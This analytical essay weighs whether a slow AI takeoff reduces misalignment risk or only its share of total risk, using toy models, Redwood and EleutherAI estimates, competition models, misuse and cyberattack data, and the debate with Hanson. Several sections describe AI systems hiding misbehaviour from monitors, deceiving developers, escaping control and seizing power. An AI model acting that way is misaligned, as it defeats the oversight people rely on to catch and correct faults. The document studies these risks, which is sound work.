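The 25% figure is a weak forecast. It rests on the assumption that all misbehaviour is self-propagating, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would settle near 1.5%. The error rate in the model also stays constant as AIs become more capable, and there is little evidence for the assumption that evading detection is about twice as productive as improving it. Nobody in the model responds to a rising rate of misbehaviour by moving money from capabilities to safety. This omission matters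 especially for takeoff speed, because political and corporate responses are repairs made at a human pace.

The idea that speed makes no difference is also an assumption, and the evidence on repair can't test it. EleutherAI estimated the four-month half-life from five Anthropic system cards, by measuring how fast known kinds of misbehaviour declined from one model to the next. It then converted this figure from calendar time to the model's time scale by comparing it with the time AI labour takes to double, about five months. But the data come from a period when AI progressed at a roughly constant pace, so they can't show what would happen to repair if progress slowed.

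If the half-life stayed at four months while the doubling time rose from five months to thirty, repair would be six times as fast relative to AI progress. That is about what is needed in the model to keep the uncooperative share below 10%. EleutherAI acknowledges the general point in an appendix, noting that takeoff speed would re-enter the equations if a source of hidden faults were tied to calendar time.

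EleutherAI's analysis even relies on a slowdown in a much worse case, where 90% of the effort to reproduce cooperative AI goes wrong. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% would then take about thirty times as much detection and repair for each unit of automation. Cutting the pace of AI progress to a tenth and investing ten times as much in safety could plausibly achieve that. The slowdown helps here because safety work continues at full strength while capabilities advance more slowly. A chip shortage that slowed both equally would help much less.

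### Risk per year and risk per step

How a longer takeoff changes the probability of catastrophe also depends on when the danger occurs. The wiki entry *State vs. step risk* distinguishes the risk of being in a dangerous situation (state risk) from the risk of moving into a new one (step risk), a distinction it traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The chance of an asteroid strike, a state risk, grows with every year that people can't deflect one. Step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, and the entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example.

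A longer takeoff raises misalignment risk if the hazard builds up with time, but not if it builds up only with capability. If the hazard of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 1% a year, the risk is 1% in a one-year takeoff and 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, in a ten-year one. If the hazard is instead 1% per step of capability and the takeoff has ten steps, the risk is 9.5% whether the takeoff lasts one year or ten.

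AI can fit either description, depending on what it is doing. Switching on a new model for the first time is a step, since its developers don't yet know its aims. Running thousands of copies of it inside a company is a continuing state, because an opportunity or an unusual instruction might set off a disaster on any day.

Existing estimates often leave open whether a longer takeoff lowers misalignment risk. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* puts the misalignment risk from AI that triples the speed of AI research at the equivalent of a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for AI that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25% for AI just able to automate it fully. These figures assume that the developer does whatever is useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against non-obvious misalignment. Redwood stresses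 that they are very uncertain.

The figures rise for several reasons. More capable models can reason more without leaving a record that people can read, so they could deceive their developers undetected. Companies will also give these models more access and check less of their work, because doing so is productive. The models are also better at escaping control and gaining power.

These estimates are for levels of capability and don't specify a length of time. If the 25% comes mostly from creating and first deploying such a system, it is the same whether the previous model came out six months or six years earlier. If it comes mostly from running the system for, say, a year before something safer replaces it, then spending three years at that level would be considerably more dangerous. Either way, the figures suggest that a year with the weaker AI is much safer than a year with the stronger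 one. Two takeoffs of equal length could therefore carry very different risks, depending on whether more of the time is spent early, with weaker AI, or late, with stronger AI.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) used continuing hazards from dangerous technologies in general to argue for speed. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and so lowers the total risk whenever survival is possible at all. If each new technology instead carries a one-off risk, developing the same technologies sooner leaves the total unchanged. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

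But their 2024 paper also contains a counterexample that fits the feedback claim well. Suppose protective measures improve over time regardless of technological progress. If dangerous technology grows slowly enough, protection outpaces it and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Past a certain growth rate, a catastrophe becomes inevitable. The argument for speed therefore depends on safety not improving independently with time, which is the *r* = 0 case in the toy model.

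*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and interprets the danger as misalignment. In the model, the transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Half of the hazard comes from having powerful models in use and half from training stronger ones. Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard at every later level.

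Gan's figures show what happens without extra learning. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or 0.69 from each half. Making the takeoff twice as long, with safety knowledge at each level of capability unchanged, doubles the half that comes from use:

1 − e^(−(2 × 0.69 + 0.69)) ≈ 87.5%.

Slowing down has raised the risk by more than 12 percentage points, but the result reverses with learning. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. The knowledge gained cuts the hazard of the remaining takeoff by almost two thirds, from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds only about 0.02 because the models are still weak, and the total risk falls to about 40%.

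A pause near the end would be far worse. By then, merely having such models in use creates a hazard of about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause carries roughly a 44% chance of catastrophe. The new knowledge would also reduce risk only for the short part of the takeoff that remains.

None of this is independent evidence that pausing works. Gan took the 75% and 40% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to match them, so the benefit of the pause and its size are both inputs. Gan's model adds the result that the benefit depends on timing. That would hold for other numbers too, as long as the hazard of having an AI model in use rises steeply with capability.

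### More developers

A slow takeoff tends to bring more companies to the frontier, and each could add a chance of failure. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of producing a misaligned AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 18.3%, the same as for ten takeoff steps with an independent 2% risk each. If their failures are fully correlated, so that either all ten produce such an AI or none does, the chance is still 2%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train models in similar ways, so a flaw in a common method would affect them all, but each also makes its own mistakes. If a shared flaw accounts for half of each developer's 2% and its own mistakes for the other half, the chance that at least one fails is about 10.5%.

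That comparison overstates the benefit of correlated failures because it leaves out the developers who could help stop a rogue AI. If failures are independent and one developer's AI goes rogue, the other nine still have AI that works as intended and can help to stop it. If they would stop half of all such attempts, the 18.3% drops to 9.6%. If failures are fully correlated, no developer has a trustworthy AI left to help. Adding developers therefore adds both chances of failure and potential defenders, and the net effect on risk depends on how often the defenders would succeed.

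All of these figures hold each developer's own risk at 2%. Competition could change that.

### Competition

In Gan's model, each company gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Two companies finish the takeoff in about 28 months with a 53% chance of catastrophe, three take 18 months with a 75% chance, and four or five take under 15 months with an 81% chance. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Requiring every company in the three-way race to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk only to about 54%, because the companies would respond by racing harder.

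Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence. Participants had to choose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind drove them towards the riskier kind. A long takeoff leaves more time for the lead to change hands, and so for more developers to fall behind. It also leaves them more time to catch up safely. An idealised race between individuals can't show which effect would be larger among companies with boards, lawyers and customers.

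Competition for customers can also encourage safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, for example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that liability and coordination can change the outcome of a race. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also argues that leading companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. That neglect is a serious problem for misalignment because, in the worst case, an AI would give customers no cause for complaint until it was too late.

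A more basic reply is that in Gan's model, competition shortens the takeoff, and takeoff is long when companies have stopped racing. Much of the competitive danger has already gone if takeoff is slow because governments enforce a common pace, but if the cause is hard research or scarce chips, rivals may spend ten years cutting corners instead of two. Gan also finds that an ideal form of open source, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately, would slow companies to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. But real releases come late and leave things out, and they also spread dangerous AI to malicious users.

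### Getting used to small failures

A long takeoff will probably contain many failures that do little damage. People may respond to the first few with investigations and pauses, then gradually come to treat them as a normal part of using AI, much as NASA did with the shuttle's damaged seals. It would also be reasonable for people to become somewhat less worried about the next small step if AI keeps getting more capable and nothing terrible happens, but that record would cover only AI too weak to take over.

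Gradual change can also deprive people of a clear signal. EleutherAI compared two simulated futures in which uncooperative AI ends up doing almost all the work. In one, the error rate jumps, and observed misbehaviour rises before the new AI has had time to learn to hide it. In the other, misbehaviour increases smoothly and the observed rate gives no obvious warning. To get the second result, however, EleutherAI had to assume that monitoring initially catches only about 7% of misbehaviour, well below the 30% it considers the plausible minimum. In most of its simulations, observed misbehaviour rises along with actual misbehaviour, so people would have a warning, although a slowly rising percentage is easy to get used to.

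The toy model gives an idea of how much habituation would cancel the benefit of a slow takeoff. With both kinds of repair at work, slowing from one step a year to a quarter of a step cuts the stock of faults from 5 to 2. For habituation to bring it back to 5, the human-paced repair rate *r* would have to fall from 1 to 0.25, making people three quarters less effective at fixing faults. That is a large drop, though perhaps not for an organisation that has stopped investigating minor incidents altogether.

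Familiarity with incidents can also lower the risk. Airlines became much safer over decades partly because investigators took near misses seriously and manufacturers acted on the findings. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to more disclosure and tighter controls, at least at the companies that report them. But those responses came within months of the first serious cases, and it is unclear whether people would still respond after two hundred incidents in a takeoff lasting fifteen years.

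### Gradual loss of human influence

Habituation makes people less inclined to intervene, but a long takeoff might also leave them unable to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or AIs coordinating to seize power.

The argument is that economies, cultures and states need people, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process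 harder to reverse.

Most of this risk isn't misalignment risk as defined here. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and this report counts a catastrophe in which every AI did what its owner wanted as institutional failure.

A longer takeoff can make a misalignment catastrophe more likely if the people who would otherwise correct misaligned AI lose influence during it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how, when people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop learning to do it and firms stop training them. After fifteen years of takeoff, few people might be able to check an AI's research or run a power grid without AI. A government that discovered a dangerous fault in its AI systems might then be unable to switch them off.

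Whether a longer takeoff makes this worse depends on whether time or capability drives the loss. Suppose the human-paced repair rate starts at 1 and shrinks by 10%, either every year or with every step of capability. The table shows how many faults there would have to be at the end of a ten-step takeoff for faults to be fixed as fast as new ones arrive, with the other numbers as before.

| Steps of progress a year | Length of takeoff | Repair rate shrinks every year | Repair rate shrinks every step |
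|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 years | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10 years | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 40 years | 9.4 | 4.2 |

If human influence declines as years pass, the ten-year takeoff is best and the slowest is worst. A slower takeoff gives people longer to fix each fault, but over forty years they lose nearly all their ability to fix anything. If influence instead declines as AI becomes more capable, the slower the takeoff, the better.

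*Gradual Disempowerment* gives some support to both versions. Skills and institutions decay over years, and adoption can continue even if capability stands still, since firms take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. But the paper's main cause of disempowerment is that AI gradually becomes a better substitute for people, and a fast takeoff would produce the same substitutes sooner. Kulveit and colleagues also warn about rapid cultural change, which counts in favour of going slowly, because societies need time to develop "antibodies" against harmful new ideas and technologies, as they did with spam and online propaganda. In the early years of a slow takeoff, people would also still hold most of the jobs and votes, and could use them to keep human oversight compulsory. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, and write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan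 for stopping gradual disempowerment.

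## Why risk from other sources may grow in a slow takeoff

The claim that a slow takeoff lowers only misalignment's share of total AI risk depends on the other sources of risk growing. People who expect them to grow assume that AI capable of helping cause a catastrophe will exist for longer before anything settles the outcome, that more people and states will get hold of it, and that defences won't improve fast enough to make up for either.

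Suppose each group that holds a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. If ten groups hold such models during a one-year takeoff, the risk is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. If an average of fifty groups hold them during a ten-year takeoff, it is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Defences that stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut this to about 5%, and they would have to stop 98% to bring it back to 1%. Risk grows with both the number of holders and the number of years, so the argument depends mostly on its premise about defences. The example also assumes that the fifty groups are on average as dangerous as the ten, though the early holders are probably large companies with a reputation to lose and the later ones may include criminal gangs.

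The extra years of a slow takeoff matter only if something removes the danger when the takeoff ends, such as an aligned superintelligence that protects people or a treaty that states can enforce. If malicious people still have dangerous AI after a one-year takeoff, they may cause the same catastrophe in year four that they would have caused during a slower one. Counting only the catastrophes that happen during takeoff would then make a fast takeoff look safer than it is.

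### Misuse and the attacks of 2026

Cyberattacks provide the most recent evidence on misuse. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that attackers were using AI agents to break into organisations' systems. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agent software that people built to test their own defences. They run it cheaply, using models anyone can download or illegally resold access to other models.

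But the agency added that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect at present, though future tools may be stealthier. Only three weeks earlier, officials said that experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The rise may therefore be very recent, or hard to measure while it is happening.

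Japan has actual counts, because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day from April to June. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, already well above the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

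These figures have large limits, because many of the breaches are only thought to involve AI and because the number of reports can rise much faster than the number of attacks. On 13 November, one attack on KARTE, an online service used by businesses, caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed its own report, that attack would produce more reports than the regulator had received in the six and a half months to mid-October. But a private survey counted 237 breach cases in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services to other businesses. Such providers had fewer than ten cases a month until the summer, so the rise doesn't come only from counting victims separately.

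Most of the October breaches (588 of 830) affected fewer than 100,000 people, and leaked customer records are far from catastrophic. Weapons are a stronger reason to worry about catastrophic misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that today's language models may not be enough to give many people biological weapons, because making such weapons takes laboratory skill and equipment. A slow takeoff could weaken that barrier, since robots that can do laboratory work would have years to become common while people still decided how to use them.

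A slow takeoff also gives defenders more time, and they have been using it. The head of the NCSC said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on security teams most likely came from more people and resources going into repairing the internet. He expected the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. A long takeoff might give defenders that time, provided people remove old flaws faster than they introduce new ones.

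Attackers may still have the advantage at first. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If this advantage lasted two years, attackers would have it throughout an eighteen-month takeoff, including when AI is most powerful, but only for the first fifth of a ten-year takeoff, while AI is still fairly weak.

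Fixing flaws can also help attackers find them, because software makers sometimes publish a fix before the update containing it reaches users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A longer takeoff doesn't close this gap unless software makers shorten the delay.

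A slow takeoff could therefore raise or lower the risk from cyberattacks. The outlook seems worse for engineered pathogens, because vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than software updates.

### How quickly capable models spread

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't take it back or cut off a user who turns out to be malicious, and users can train away its safeguards. The time that open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore roughly measures how long only a few developers control access to a dangerous ability.

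In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

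Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Also, his index measures general ability, while misuse depends on particular skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure falls within the range of the other estimates.

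These lags are weak evidence about whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) warn against judging all past models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The difference between 71 days in 2024 and 64 days in 2026 is also too small to show a trend.

If open models trail the best closed models by a few months, whether a slow takeoff helps defenders depends on the cause of the lag. On the capability index used earlier, a takeoff runs from 100 to 200. If open models are always 90 days behind because copying takes that long, defenders with the best closed model are 30 points ahead in a 300-day takeoff but only 2.5 points ahead in a ten-year one. If open models are always 10 points behind because their makers have fewer chips, defenders have 30 days to prepare for each new ability in the fast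 takeoff and a year in the slow one, so a slow takeoff would help them a great deal. We can't tell from the measured lags which case holds, because they all come from a period of rapid progress.

### War

A state might start a war over AI because it fears that a rival's AI will soon leave it defenceless. This fear is more urgent in a fast takeoff, because a government that expects to lose its independence within six months has a strong reason to bomb the rival's data centres now and little time to negotiate. In a slow takeoff, the balance of power shifts more gradually, so governments have time to agree on limits and work out how to inspect each other's computing.

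A slow takeoff has more years in which a crisis could escalate into war. More states would probably have advanced military AI by the end, and each would have had longer to prepare an attack. If a one-year takeoff carries a 3% chance of such a war, a ten-year takeoff has a lower risk of war only if the chance averages less than about 0.3% a year.

The early nuclear age gave states time to acquire weapons as well as to negotiate safeguards. One state had nuclear weapons in 1945, and five had tested them by 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to set up an emergency hotline, a fairly simple safeguard, until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. AI could be harder to limit, because the same data centre can serve both hospitals and an army.

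Any estimate of AI risk from sources other than misalignment has to leave out wars that would have happened without AI. A nuclear war unrelated to AI is more likely during a ten-year takeoff than a one-year takeoff because ten years is longer. Counting such wars would make the other sources of AI risk look larger in a slow takeoff than they are.

A slow takeoff seems likely to reduce the temptation to strike suddenly but create more occasions for conflict, so it is hard to guess whether the overall risk of war would rise or fall.

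### Concentration of power

A slow takeoff makes it harder for one developer to seize power suddenly. Suppose the nearest rival is 93 days behind, which is Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model. In a 100-day takeoff, the rival has reached only 107 on the capability index when the leader reaches 200. In a ten-year takeoff, the rival is at about 197.5. The leader's AI would find it far easier to overpower the rival's in the 100-day takeoff. If the leader has much better private models, its real lead is larger, but it would need a lead of years to have the same advantage in a ten-year takeoff.

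The spread of AI models makes misuse more likely, but it also protects against domination by one company. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung identify this tension in the release of open weights, which gives more people a chance to misuse powerful AI but keeps it from being controlled by only a few. A slow takeoff can raise some risks from sources other than misalignment while lowering others.

A slow takeoff does less to stop people who already have power from extending it gradually. Over ten years, a government could replace police officers, civil servants and soldiers with obedient AI, one department at a time. Each step might provoke less resistance than a sudden coup would. Voters in a democracy could object in at least two elections during that time, provided the government still held fair ones. In a dictatorship, the main check is that officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a slow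 takeoff gives the ruler more time to replace them.

A takeover of one country is also a smaller catastrophe than a takeover of the world. When many countries have comparable AI, national power grabs become more numerous because more governments are able to attempt one, but it is harder for any country to dominate the rest. A slow takeoff therefore probably lowers the risk of the worst outcome, in which one group permanently rules everyone.

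### Harmful competition

Competition can do harm even when every AI works as intended, as when firms and ministries hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do. In a six-month takeoff, most hospitals and banks would have barely begun to adopt AI, but over fifteen years they could rebuild their operations around it and lose the ability to work without it. A slow takeoff also gives companies longer to catch up with their rivals, and each one that does puts more pressure on the others to deploy AI before testing it properly.

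Early accidents in a slow takeoff may persuade rivals that rushing is dangerous, which would relieve some of the competitive pressure. A slow takeoff also gives governments time to set common rules, which matter particularly for competition because no firm wants to be the only careful one. For example, if a government requires every hospital to keep enough staff to run without AI, no hospital will lose patients to a cheaper competitor that has cut those staff. However, the government has to make the rule before the staff leave, and companies that profit from the new arrangements will have had more years to lobby against it.

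Of the four sources, competition is the one for which the case that risk would grow in a slow takeoff is strongest, because its harm comes from changes that take years. The risk could still fall if governments acted early, but their record so far gives little reason to think they reliably would.

### Evidence the share claim would need

Evidence about misalignment can't settle whether these other risks grow in a slow takeoff. Suppose every remedy for misaligned AI failed on stronger systems, so that a slow takeoff did not lower the risk of misalignment. Misuse, war and the other risks might still be no more likely than in a fast takeoff, in which case misalignment's share of total risk would be the same in both.

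The share claim requires evidence that the other sources together are riskier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one that reaches the same capability. The attacks of 2026 suggest that misuse grows as AI improves and spreads, but this could also happen in a fast takeoff, only sooner, so the attacks don't provide that comparison. AI also advanced very quickly during those months, which makes them odd evidence about slow progress.

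It would be more useful to track the damage done with models of one ability level over several years. People can keep using GLM 5.3 long after better models appear, for example, so researchers could follow it and others of similar strength. If attacks rose for a few months and then fell as software makers fixed the weaknesses, spending longer at that level would add little risk. If attacks continued at the same rate, each extra year would add about as much risk as the last. The present record covers only a few months, which is too short to distinguish these patterns.

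A slow takeoff might instead raise misalignment's share of total AI risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover by AI. Whether people misuse AI depends on their motives, their access and how closely others watch them, but society can no longer restrain a sufficiently powerful AI once it is out and wants control. If a slow takeoff helps mainly by giving institutions time to adapt, it might reduce the risk from misuse by a larger factor than the risk from misalignment, leaving misalignment as a larger share of a smaller total. This argument is weaker for a gradual takeover by AI, which social conditions can also prevent.

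### How alignment can make misuse easier

Misuse may also grow because people succeed in correcting misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of an AI with no alignment would be extremely hard, because the user couldn't rely on it to carry out a plan. A terrorist group, for example, could do little with an AI that abandons its plans partway through. Many alignment techniques make AI more reliable for both good and bad aims.

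Training on human ratings makes a model behave more as the raters want, whoever they are. A related method, constitutional AI, uses an AI to supply the ratings. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the method, acknowledges that it could make harmful systems easier to train. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and can make the model more or less honest. Developers could use any of these methods to make an AI pursue their own aims, or a government could force them to make it pursue the government's.

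How much a technique adds to misuse depends on who can use it. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to get around its restrictions with prompts. Retraining a model takes more access, and changing its internal activity takes access that normally only the developer has. If a model's weights are public, everyone has the access needed for all three techniques.

Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes misuse harder. But users keep finding ways around refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. An AI is dangerous if it follows instructions reliably enough to complete a complex plan but does not reliably refuse to help with a malicious plan.

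Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this tradeoff is inevitable. Some philosophers argue that an aligned AI, by definition, does whatever its operators want. The reply is that this depends on whose interests the AI serves. If it gives weight to everyone's interests, its operators can't simply direct it against the rest of humanity. This protection is weaker in practice because someone could still retrain the AI to serve only them.

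There may be other ways to reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not reliable enough for elaborate misuse, though a partly aligned AI could also be both prone to takeover and useful for misuse. An AI's goals might match people's current goals but not change whenever its operators' goals do, which would make it harder to redirect but could leave it misaligned later. Research on *robustness*, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable when users try to manipulate it, does not enable misuse as directly. Many social measures should lower both risks, including outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm and anything that reduces racing between developers.

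The size of the tradeoff also depends on which alignment work people add. Customers won't pay for an AI that ignores them, so companies would make their models fairly obedient even if nobody worried about takeover. A terrorist would then already have an AI that follows instructions, and may gain little from further work to detect an AI's hidden plan to seize power. Teaching an agent to stay within its sandbox, as Anthropic has done, is also unlikely to help terrorists. Research that makes AI carry out any instruction more faithfully, over longer plans, is a greater concern.

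Correcting misalignment could increase the risk of misuse, as these invented figures illustrate. Suppose that if an AI doesn't reliably obey the people who control it, there is a 40% chance that it causes a misalignment catastrophe. If it does, there is a 10% chance that someone uses it to cause a different catastrophe. Suppose also that correction during a slow takeoff raises the chance that the AI reliably obeys from 50% to 80%.

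| | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | Total | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 50% × 40% = 20% | 50% × 10% = 5% | 25% | 80% |
| With correction | 20% × 40% = 8% | 80% × 10% = 8% | 16% | 50% |

Misalignment risk has fallen by 12 percentage points, as the feedback claim predicts. Misuse risk has risen by three points because correction worked. The strict share claim fails here because it requires misalignment risk to stay constant, but its main idea, that other sources of risk grow and reduce misalignment's share, is true alongside the feedback claim.

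In this example, correction lowers total risk because making an unreliable AI reliable cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 10%. If models also spread so widely during the takeoff that the 10% became 30%, misuse risk would be 24% and the total 32%, higher than the original 25%. Without correction, the total would be higher still, at 35%. Leaving misalignment uncorrected would be safer only if a reliable AI were more likely to lead to catastrophe than an unreliable one.

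## How arguments slide from one claim to the other

An argument about takeoff can start from a true claim about one kind of risk and end with a conclusion about another, because nobody has stated the premise connecting them. Five such inferences are easy to make.

| Starting point | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff is unlikely | AI risk deserves little work now | Gradual takeoff is fairly safe too, or leaves time to start later |
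| Arguments about misuse and war have become prominent | The misalignment argument has weakened | People took up the new arguments because the old one failed |
| Most bad futures would not be takeovers by misaligned AI | Such a takeover is unlikely | Bad futures are themselves unlikely |
| Misalignment is implausible or correctable | Total AI risk is low | The other sources of risk are small |
| Slow takeoff is safer for alignment | Slow takeoff is safer overall | Other risks grow by less than misalignment risk falls |

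Few people state these inferences this plainly. The published texts that come closest usually argue for the missing premise or reject the inference.

### Sudden takeoff and the case for waiting

In 2017 the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI risk needed little of society's attention yet, because he thought foom was improbable. By foom, he meant that one small AI project improves so fast that within months it outgrows the rest of the world put together. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Wei Dai's 2019 reply, quotes him as calling foom "still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now".

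Foom being unlikely isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a gradual takeoff also carries misalignment risk. Suppose foom has a 5% chance of happening and would lead to a misalignment catastrophe half the time, while a gradual takeoff would lead to one 5% of the time. Foom then contributes 2.5 percentage points of misalignment risk (5% × 50%) and gradual takeoff contributes 4.75 (95% × 5%), for a total of about 7%. Ruling out foom would lower the total to 5%.

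In his argument about gradual takeoffs, Hanson pointed out that firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. He saw no reason for these methods to fail with AI unless one system outgrew everything that could restrain it.

Hanson gave further reasons for waiting in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more about AI later, and that resources saved now will pay for more work then. He also said that most technologies go wrong on a small scale and fairly often, as cars do, so engineers can study real failures. He compared building a field of AI safety too early to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field for the study of nuclear war.

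Hanson thought that how early to start depends on how "lumpy" progress is. If human-level AI could arrive in a single leap, at an unknown date two centuries away on average, the chance of it arriving next year would be half a per cent, and he agreed that this would be high enough to justify doing something at once. If it takes many small advances, researchers can roughly judge how far they have come, and a field that is only halfway there won't finish in five years. Hanson expected small advances because citations in every academic field are spread over many papers, and the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800.

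Hanson's argument combines the feedback claim with a forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast looks far less plausible now that the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. His expectation of small steps has held up much better. Hanson told AI Impacts that he had no objection to Paul Christiano's approach to alignment if existing techniques would produce human-level AI within twenty years. He just thought this was unlikely, and disliked how much attention AI risk took from other possible futures. So his own reasoning now supports working on the problem.

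Dai gave four reasons for urgency that don't require a single AI to take over the world:

- AIs far more capable than people may not respect human property rights.
- Alignment may be such a costly addition to a design that aligned AIs can't catch up if unaligned ones come first.
- AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligent AIs may be able to talk people out of their own values, and may arrive soon after human-level AI has made it obvious that alignment is hard.

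Foom involves both great speed and the dominance of one system, and these reasons mainly show that dominance isn't necessary. The worries about the economy and persuasion still depend on events moving fast by human standards, so they would be somewhat weaker in a takeoff lasting thirty years. The worries about property and catching up would weaken less.

In the comments, Hanson replied that solving problems mostly takes total resources, not time, so people can wait for a warning and then make a large push. The disagreement about waiting is mainly about whether this is true. One commenter guessed that a software project's output equals the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If work is counted in person-years, a thousand people working only the last five years of a twenty-year period do 25 times as much as ten people working all twenty (5,000 against 200).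 Under the logarithmic rule, they do a quarter less (5 × 3 = 15 against 20 × 1 = 20).

Another commenter thought alignment was like inventing general relativity, which fifty mediocre physicists could not have done without Einstein. But if the solution is a single breakthrough that any small team might make, having many teams search independently would still help. Dai suspected that the safest approaches depend on philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, which would make ten years' warning almost useless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much.

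On the fairest reading, Hanson was mostly giving advice about timing. He said that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, and that a few people should always be watching for signs that the time had come. His comparison with firms and nations suggests that he thought the risk was low, but his case for waiting doesn't depend on that, because even a very serious problem can be one to work on later.

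Doubts about the older arguments don't have to lead to less work on AI safety either. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted much better analysis before he would urge people doing other good work to switch to AI. He still supported continuing to expand the field of AI safety.

### New arguments beside the old one

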